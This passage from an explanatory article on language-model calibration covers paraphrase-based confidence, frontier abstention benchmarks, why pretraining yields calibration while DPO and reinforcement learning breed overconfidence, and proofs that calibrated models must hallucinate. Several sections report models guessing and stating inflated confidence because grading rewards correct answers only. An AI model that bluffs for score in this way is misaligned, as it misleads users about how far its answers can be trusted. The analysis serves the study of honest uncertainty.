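| BERT-large (masked) | 19.3% | 0.452 | 0.302 | 0.198 |
| OPT-125M | 15.6% | 0.299 | 0.153 | 0.116 |
| OPT-6.7B | 42.8% | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.0% | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2% | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |

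The errors are adaptive calibration errors with 20 bins. Averaging over several wordings gave every model in the table a lower error than a single wording did, and the masked models improved most in absolute terms. A single wording overstates a model's confidence because it hides that another wording would have produced a different answer.

When the wordings disagreed, the researchers kept the answer with the lowest confidence, which complicates the comparison. Suppose four wordings give Florence, with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and one gives Rome with 0.4. The method chooses Rome with a confidence of 0.08. That low confidence may be well calibrated, since Rome is probably wrong, but a user would rather have Florence with a confidence of 0.68. The drop from 0.441 to 0.144 for RoBERTa-large therefore reflects a change in the answers as well as in their confidence. Repeating the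 test with the most common answer would show how much of the improvement remains.

RoBERTa-large's low error also doesn't mean that its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. With an accuracy of 21%, a constant confidence of 0.21 would give a Brier score of 0.167, only slightly worse than the 0.158 for its averaged confidence. For Gemma 7B, with an accuracy of 62%, the corresponding scores are 0.235 and 0.083, so its confidence does separate correct answers from wrong ones. Choosing the least confident answer will have changed the accuracy somewhat, but not enough to account for the gap between Gemma 7B's two scores.

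If two wordings of a question with one right answer produce different answers, at least one answer is wrong, so confidence should fall. Agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, because the model may be repeating an error. Using only the share of agreeing wordings as the confidence gave worse Brier scores (0.254 for RoBERTa-large and 0.191 for OPT-6.7B) than also including the token probabilities (0.158 and 0.110). When all five wordings produce the same wrong answer, agreement alone gives a confidence of 1 and the maximum penalty. If the model gave that answer a probability of 0.5 each time, averaging the probabilities gives a confidence of 0.5 and a quarter of that penalty.

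ParaRel's most-common-object baseline is perfectly consistent but only 23.1% accurate. If agreement across paraphrases were used as the measure of confidence, every answer from this baseline would get a confidence of 1, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.77. Real models are less extreme, but Zheng and colleagues found that models that are more consistent when right also tend to be more consistent when wrong, so agreement is least useful as a warning of errors in those models.

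### Harder questions and longer lists of options

Calibration scores depend heavily on the questions. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the ECE of 12 models ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 on SimpleQA but from 0.03 to 0.14 on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The lower ECE on MedQA may reflect higher accuracy rather than better self-assessment. GPT-4o got 91.3% of MedQA right with an ECE of 0.035, so its average confidence was between 88% and 95%. On SimpleQA, it got 21.4% right with an ECE of 0.705. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence there was 92%. It therefore seems to have been about equally confident on both tests, and its ECE was low on the one where it was usually right.

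Some models did lower their confidence on harder questions, but by far less than their accuracy fell. By the same calculation, GPT-oss-120B's average confidence fell from about 90% on MedQA to 70% on SimpleQA, while its accuracy fell from 91% to 12%. Kissling and colleagues also found that more accurate models had lower calibration errors. They worry that calibration may be improving mainly because models are right more often, rather than because they are better at judging when they are wrong.

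Şenol and colleagues chose questions beyond the models' knowledge, about invented entities, events after training ended and very obscure facts. A fourth category asked for a value the researchers had removed from a document. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest ECE, 0.14, and Gemma 4 31B the highest, 0.74. For the invented entities and missing values, every substantive answer is wrong, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. These figures mostly measure how sure the models are when they make something up and are a poor guide to their calibration on ordinary questions.

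When confidence is calculated relative to a fixed list of candidate answers, the length of the list affects calibration. Some BEAR relations have 60 candidates, and Kissling and colleagues varied how many of them the model compared. In autoregressive models with fewer than a billion parameters, adding candidates lowered confidence faster than accuracy, so calibration improved. For Qwen3.5-4B and BERT-base, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so calibration error grew before it shrank. The error levelled off at 15 to 20 candidates for masked models and the larger autoregressive models.

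A short list of wrong candidates can leave out alternatives that would have drawn probability away from the model's choice. OPT-6.7B had an error of 0.154 on BEAR but 0.323 on a data set with four options per question, although its accuracy was slightly higher there. GPT-2 Large had an error of 0.33 on BEAR questions cut down to five options, with a similar accuracy. This suggests the shorter list explains most of the difference between the data sets.

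### Frontier models

Current closed-book tests of frontier models mostly measure abstention. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no tools and were told to answer only if they were confident. The benchmark has two main scores:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not answered)

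Answering raises a model's expected net score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, so the score tests whether confidence is on the correct side of 50%. It can't distinguish justified confidence of 60% from justified confidence of 95%. In November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, for Claude Opus 4.1. Only three models scored above 0, so declining every question, which scores 0, would have placed fourth among 36 models. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81%, giving it a net score of about −10.

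Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the October 2026 update removed questions that had become too easy. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. It is much more accurate than its predecessors but still often guesses when it lacks the answer. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since the model with the third-lowest rate, 8%, has only 1.7 billion parameters.

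In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of its system card. On a harder multilingual test, built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it replied "Unsure" to 55.2% of questions and was wrong on 12.1%. A successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, according to Anthropic's September 2026 system card. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the additional answers were right a little less than half the time.

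*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated probabilities of 15 models from early 2026 or before on 200 private questions with four options each. Only a quarter of the questions are close to closed-book recall, asking for specific words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The rest cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation and facts the model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The last column of the table below shows the Brier score each model would have got by always stating its overall accuracy.

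| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
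| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with random guessing at a stated confidence of 25%, which scores 0.1875, and five models do worse than that. But a model that is right between 25% and 75% of the time would also do worse if it always stated its own accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 misses the baseline, yet its confidence is more informative than such a constant would be. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adds nothing by this measure, and Flash-Lite's is actively misleading. The two models tied for first place also differ, because Gemini's score owes more to its accuracy and Claude's more to its confidence.

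Because the benchmark mixes tasks, a model can look much better informed by being confident about calculations and stating 25% for unknowable facts, even if it can't tell which book passages it remembers. Some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models declined to quote from books for copyright reasons, and the benchmark counted each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. The human tester had internet access and a minute per question, so the human result doesn't measure memory.

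Results from tasks that supply documents can look quite different and shouldn't count as evidence about stored facts. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gave models 41 financial questions, three times each, with the documents needed to answer them. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence every time, averaging 98.5%, and was right 82.9% of the time. When Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90%, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time. The test is small, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong, so the size of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy is uncertain. The grader didn't affect the model's stated confidence, which varied so little that it gave users almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

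## How pretraining produces calibration and later training disturbs it

Post-trained models are often overconfident about facts. Base models are often much better calibrated when confidence means the share of sampled answers that agree in meaning, even though their developers train them only to predict text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain this by noting that a miscalibrated model predicts text less well than it could.

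### What semantic calibration means

Nakkiran and colleagues use a function B to sort the replies to each question x into classes with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. The model's probability for a class k is the total probability of the replies in it:

π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all replies z with B(x, z) = k

The class with the highest probability, k*, counts as the model's answer, and its probability is the semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, at every level of confidence c,

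P(k* is correct | π(k* | x) = c) = c

The definition says nothing about how accurate the probabilities of the less likely answers are.

### Why a miscalibrated model could have predicted better

Suppose that a model is right only 60% of the time where it is 70% confident. On those questions, it could lower the probability of its favourite answer to 0.6 and share the difference among the other answers in proportion. The correct answer would become less likely on 60% of the questions and more likely on the other 40%. On average, the loss per question would fall by

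0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

Training makes changes that reduce the loss, so a well-trained base model should already reflect this one. The same argument rules out underconfidence, because if a model was right 80% of the time but assigned a lower probability, raising that probability would reduce the loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly semantically calibrated if and only if no adjustment of a particular kind lowers its loss. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every reply in the most probable class by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The theorem holds for any way of grouping replies into classes, and a companion theorem covers nearly calibrated models.

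A language model can't adjust a whole reply at once, because it writes one token at a time. Let r be the factor for the favourite class (0.64 in the example, which turns odds of 7:3 into 6:4). Let g be the chance that a reply with a given opening token will end up in that class. The new probability of the opening token is then proportional to

old probability × (1 − g + r × g)

If the favourite answer is Paris, the token "Paris" has a g of 1, and its probability falls by 14%. "Rome" has a g of 0, and its probability rises by a third. "The" could begin either answer, and its probability stays the same if 70% of the replies that start with it go on to name Paris. The model therefore needs to predict, before it starts writing, which answer its reply is likely to give, but it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

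### Which steps are proved

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with access to these values of g could make the adjustment with a small addition to its network. To conclude that training would find this addition, they assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. Earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of this assumption. If a small network can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments can't further reduce the loss of a somewhat larger network trained to the lowest possible loss.

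Their overall conclusion is therefore a conjecture that a base model will be semantically calibrated on questions similar to its training text if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. They don't expect accurate probabilities for every possible answer, because that would require far more adjustments than a model could learn.

The same reasoning may explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident. Their developers care more about accuracy than loss and often continue training while the loss on unseen images gets worse, whereas developers of language models stop before the loss on unseen text rises.

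### Tests by answer style

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. They took factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and mostly competition mathematics problems from OpenMathInstruct-2. Each prompt included five worked examples in the required style, and they sampled 50 replies per question.

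| | Word or phrase | One sentence | Reasoning first (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Calibrated | Calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. At least for this readout, this makes it less likely that calibration improves only because models are right more often. Earlier studies, however, found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

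The researchers tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers on GSM8K from the question alone. The models were well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. Both prediction and calibration were poor for answers given after reasoning and for the smallest model's one-sentence answers. This is only a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style, but it fits the theory. The add-on needs no answer key, so researchers could use it to predict poor calibration before grading any answers.

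### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. Two charts compare the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the options in MMLU exam questions with how often those options were right. The probabilities matched the frequencies almost perfectly before post-training and clearly less well afterwards.

Developers rarely publish such comparisons now. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. Most of the newer evidence comes from open models, whose developers also release the base versions.

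Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 on TriviaQA, using average token probability as the measure of confidence. The post-trained versions were worse calibrated in all three families, with ECEs of 0.17 to 0.34. Olmo 2's developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, and every copy was worse calibrated than the base model.

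Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, separated two effects of post-training on MMLU. When the base and post-trained models chose the same option, their processing was similar through most of the layers, but the post-trained model ended up more confident without being more accurate. When the models chose different options, their processing diverged sharply at a middle layer.

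### Near-certain errors

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts near-certain errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Average calibration error doesn't show how often these occur. The paper tested five pairs of base and post-trained models on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. Post-training multiplied the number of near-certain errors by 10 to 35.

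Post-training also increased the number of near-certain right answers, which makes the raw multiples misleading. It is fairer to ask what share of the near-certain answers were wrong, which follows from the paper's counts:

| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, post-trained | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
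| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

If we take the average token probability as a model's confidence, a calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of these answers. All five base models meet this standard, but none of the post-trained models do.

The exact figures are doubtful because the paper's tables are inconsistent. In one, post-training lowers Mistral 7B's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, while in another it raises accuracy on both data sets. Errors made with near-certain confidence increase steeply in all the tables.

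When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each of these questions, 68.4% of the errors came back unchanged, so repeated sampling did not expose most of them. They report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51, about chance level, in post-trained ones.

Part of the increase comes from the chat format. Huang and colleagues also gave the post-trained models the questions as plain text, without the markers that set out a conversation:

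| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

With plain text, about half of the increase in near-certain errors remains for Mistral, a third for Qwen and a seventh for Llama. These counts don't support the researchers' claim that the changed weights cause most of the increase. A large effect of the format would fit the earlier finding that models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own.

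Post-training may also make a model's wording more uniform, which would raise the token probabilities of its answers without changing its semantic confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping replies by meaning and still found overconfidence.

### How rewards and preferences concentrate probability

Suppose that what a model has learned supports Florence as a composer's birthplace with 60% probability and Rome with 40%, and let q be the probability that it answers "Florence". Next-token training on text with the same mix of answers favours a q of 0.6. Reinforcement learning, in which the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, gives an expected reward of

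0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q is 1, so the model should always answer "Florence". That raises the accuracy of a single reply from 52% to 60%, but it also raises the model's semantic confidence to 100%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) adds that rewarding only correctness encourages a model to guess when it is unsure.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed this effect when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with such a reward. The model's average confidence on problems from a 2024 competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also calculated ECE using only the bins in which confidence exceeded accuracy, so that gains in accuracy would not hide worse calibration. This restricted ECE rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

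Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that, without a term that encourages variety, the best policy puts all its probability on one correct reply. The argument shows only that this is one of the best policies, because any mixture of correct replies earns the same reward. Such certainty is a problem only when the model is equally certain about new questions and gets them wrong. Ma and colleagues expect this to happen because a network tends to respond to similar inputs in similar ways.

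Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies in which a rater has marked one as better. The loss for a pair is

−ln σ(β × Δ)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred reply over the other, and β is a setting. The loss always falls as Δ grows. Huang and colleagues conclude that DPO keeps pushing a model towards certainty, even about facts it never learned.

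Disagreement among raters sets a limit, but the limit can still be extreme. If 60% of raters prefer "Florence" to "Rome", the average loss is lowest when σ(β × Δ) is 0.6. With β at 0.1, a common choice, Δ is then about 4.05. A model that began with equal probabilities for the two replies would end up favouring "Florence" by 58 to 1.

Huang and colleagues also followed one Llama 3.1 model through three stages of post-training. Its answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so a change in length can't explain the trend:

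| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After training on example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with checked answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The middle two columns are shares of all questions. The last stage raised the share of wrong answers only slightly, but this model had already been through DPO, so the table doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do to a base model.

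### Post-training that does less harm

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the theory gives less reason to expect it to harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The version with supervised fine-tuning alone was better calibrated than the one that also had DPO, which was badly miscalibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

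Supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration in the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 models. The theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, so this result doesn't contradict it. The example conversations used for fine-tuning may contain few trivia questions, and may include confident answers to questions the model can't answer. The studies also measured confidence differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

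Post-training doesn't harm the calibration of every confidence measure equally. Tan and colleagues tested three post-trained models on five data sets, and stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Stated confidence was still poorly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.15 to 0.48.

Later post-trained models can also be better calibrated than earlier ones. In results from Scale AI on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, OpenAI's o1 stated an average confidence of 93% but was right only 8.0% of the time. The later o3 stated an average of 55% and was right 20.3% of the time. About three quarters of the reduction in the gap between confidence and accuracy came from lower confidence, and the rest from higher accuracy. These results don't show how either model compares with its base version.

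The reward itself can account for calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out conditions under which a reward favours both accuracy and calibration, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) applies such a reward to sampled answers. Overconfidence therefore results from rewarding correctness alone, and other rewards can avoid it.

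### Why reasoning can raise accuracy and spoil calibration

When a base model reasons before answering, its semantic confidence is often too low. Suppose it writes 50 solutions to a math problem, and 30 reach the right answer while 20 contain slips that lead to 20 different wrong answers. The right answer is the most common, but its semantic confidence is only 60%. If most problems follow this pattern, the most common answer will almost always be right, and the model will be underconfident by about 40 percentage points. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this on GSM8K.

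The model could lower its loss by shifting more probability to its most common answer. But to do that, it would have to predict the answer before writing the first token, and on a hard problem it can't do so until it has worked through the steps. Reasoning is useful because it leads to answers the model couldn't have given immediately, which is also why the model can't calibrate them in advance. The same base models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so the subject doesn't explain the miscalibration.

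The underconfidence also depends on comparing confidence with the accuracy of the most common answer. In the example, a single solution is right 60% of the time, so 60% confidence is about right for a user who reads only one solution. It is far too low for a user who takes the most common answer from 50 solutions.

The tests with reasoning covered only mathematics. When a model reasons about a birthplace, it may be retrieving a stored fact, and its wrong answers may repeat one misconception instead of varying. Voting would then not correct the error, and the confidence could be too high instead of too low.

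### What "base models are calibrated" covers

The claim that pretraining produces calibration is well supported for direct answers to questions of a kind common in the training text, when the prompt first gives a few examples in the same format. This support applies only when confidence is measured as either the probability of an option in a multiple-choice question or the semantic confidence at a temperature of 1. A model that is calibrated at a temperature of 1 will look overconfident at lower temperatures.

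The overconfidence that Kissling and colleagues found in the BEAR study doesn't contradict this claim, because single-sentence likelihood tests measure something else. These tests include no worked examples to show that a true answer should follow, and they score only the continuations on a list.

BEAR also balances how often each answer is correct, which ordinary text does not. Suppose that, among people a model has no other information about, three times as many in its training text were born in France as in Belgium. The model should give France a confidence of 75%. On a test with equal numbers from each country, that answer will be right only half the time, so the model will be overconfident even though it learned the frequencies in its training text perfectly.

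A base model's probabilities can also be poorly calibrated for answers that another model has chosen. Tan and colleagues used base models to score answers from their post-trained versions by average token probability. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 to 0.11 on TriviaQA but 0.16 to 0.32 on three other sets of open questions.

The theory does not guarantee calibration on unfamiliar questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA because its questions about common misconceptions are not typical of the training text. Similarly, the small model trained on artificial biographies became overconfident about invented people who were not in its training data.

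Even on familiar questions, good overall calibration can hide miscalibration within groups. A model could be overconfident about composers and underconfident about painters, and the two errors could cancel out. Under the theory, a model should be calibrated within a group only if it can easily recognise the questions in that group. It can easily tell composers from painters, but it has no simple way to identify the composers whose birthplaces its sources got wrong.

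## Why a calibrated base model must get some rare facts wrong

A base model's confidence can match its accuracy even when many of its answers are wrong. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the stronger result that a calibrated base model must produce false statements about some kinds of fact, even if its training text contains none. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a model.

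### Facts with no pattern

The proof concerns facts that can't be worked out from other facts. One example in the paper is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Birthdays are similar, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. Arithmetic is different because a model that has learned to compare numbers can write true inequalities that nobody has written before.

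A model can learn a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday, only if the fact appears in its training text. The error rate therefore depends on how much the text leaves out, which can be estimated with a method from Alan Turing that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays n times and we draw one more mention from the same kind of source. Each of the n + 1 mentions is equally likely to be the last. The last mention is new exactly when its fact occurs only once among all n + 1. So the chance that the next mention is new equals the expected share of the n + 1 mentions whose fact occurs exactly once.

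For example, a text might contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, with eight for each of 100 famous people and one for each of 200 other people. The estimate is 200/1,000, so about 20% of further mentions would give a birthday that is not in the text. The 20% is a share of mentions. The share of people who appear only once is higher, at two thirds.

### From missing facts to errors

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if, for any given probability, all the statements it produces with that probability have an average frequency equal to it in the kind of text the model learned from.

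A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would not be calibrated, because it would give all its probability to statements that make up only 80% of birthday mentions. A calibrated model has to give about 20% to birthdays it has never seen. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

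The errors need not fall on facts that appeared once in the training text, since an ideal model could memorise those. The number of such facts only indicates how many others are missing from the text. Kalai and Vempala use a model that memorises its training facts to show that their bound can't be raised much. The model repeats those facts 80% of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20% of its statements are false.

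For n mentions, their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ share of mentions seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

The third term is tiny if false statements vastly outnumber true ones. With a million combinations of food and restaurant for each person's lunch, it is about 0.0003. For birthdays it is 300/364, or about 0.82, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The bound also requires all unseen statements to be equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala relax this requirement, but the third term is then larger.

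They also point out that the argument doesn't explain invented book titles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Publishers and authors advertise their books, so most titles appear many times in the training data. Errors about them must have another cause, such as a model too small to store all of that data.

### Judging whether a statement is valid

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a more general bound by comparing two tasks, writing statements and judging whether they are valid. Any language model can act as a judge if we accept the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. If it judges badly, it must also write false statements:

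err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false.
- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| members. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate as a judge ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and half are random members of E. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
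- δ compares two totals for the accepted statements: the probability the model gives them and their share of the training distribution. It is the size of the difference.

The proof covers the judge's two kinds of mistake. The judge accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting one adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

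The other mistake is to reject a valid statement. Suppose the rejected valid statements make up 20% of the training distribution. They add 10% to err_iiv. The model also gives the statements it rejects, valid and false together, a total probability within δ of 20%. The valid ones can receive very little of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, which limits their total to |V|/|E|. The rest must go to false statements.

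A numerical case shows how close the bound can come. A text mentions 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned the birthdays of 800 of them. For each of the other 200, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each person has two valid statements (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or 0.0055. For an unknown person, each date gets 1/365 of that person's probability, just under the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects the right dates of these 200 people and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is half of 20%, or 0.10, and δ is zero. The bound is

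err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 0.0055 − 0 = 0.1945

The true error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.1995.

Kalai and colleagues also apply this result to facts that appear once. If N is the number of training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

This version works for birthdays, but it needs a lot of data. If the share seen once is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples and 8% with a million. With a thousand examples, there is no guaranteed minimum.

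The inequality also covers errors unrelated to rare facts, because a model can fail to distinguish valid from invalid text for many reasons. Some old language models chose each word from the previous two. Such a model uses only "out of" to continue both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered either 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

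### What a model gives up by abstaining

The bound constrains the error rate only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, for much the same reason that it produces semantic calibration. But a model can avoid errors if it doesn't have to match its training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a database of answers and a calculator, and returns "I don't know" for everything else.

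In the example, the model could treat the 200 people whose birthdays it doesn't know in several ways:

| Response about an unknown person | False statements | δ | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads probability over all dates | 19.9% | 0 | 19.5% |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0.20 | None |
| Always the same guessed date | About 19.9% | About 0.20 | None |

Abstaining moves the 20% from the error rate to δ. The training text gives a date for these people and never includes "I don't know", so a model that abstains no longer matches it. If the text included such admissions, a calibrated model would abstain as often as they appear. The last row shows that giving up calibration doesn't by itself prevent errors. A model that settles on one guess has the same δ as one that abstains, but is still almost always wrong about these people.

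Experiments measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which covers every level of confidence, while δ compares two totals at a single threshold, which is about 0.3% for a birthday question. A low δ is a weak requirement, and Kalai and colleagues note that a model giving every statement the same probability would meet it. This makes the theorem stronger, because it applies to more models. But a low ECE doesn't guarantee a low δ. The abstaining model in the table answers 800 questions with full confidence and gets them all right, so the ECE of its answers is zero while δ is 0.20. A model can therefore be truthful and have a low ECE, but it can't avoid errors about unseen facts while still predicting text as a base model should.

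The theorem also doesn't cover contradictions. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong, although they had told it to answer only if it knew. In the table, the model that spreads its probability and the one that guesses have the same error rate, but the first would repeat a date only once in 365 tries and the second would always repeat it. The share of facts seen once also doesn't set a lower bound on errors about facts that the model has stored but fails to recall.

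### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, so the theorem can't explain why chatbots still make things up. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 1% chance of being right then earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so abstaining is never the best choice. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice test, where a wild guess might be right but a blank always scores zero.

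Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details. The researchers argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

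The incentive to guess is real, and reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers also creates it during training. It is less clear how much guessing this incentive explains, because the paper reports no experiment in which changing the grading made models guess less. Developers can also reduce guessing before leaderboards change their grading, as the very low hallucination rates of two Gemini 4 models on AA-Omniscience show.

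Some errors don't come from guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can also reproduce common human misconceptions. A model that is 95% sure of a myth has no reason to abstain under any ordinary grading scheme.

### Penalties at a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers. The instructions would state a threshold t and the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c then expects

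c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t.

| Threshold | Penalty | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

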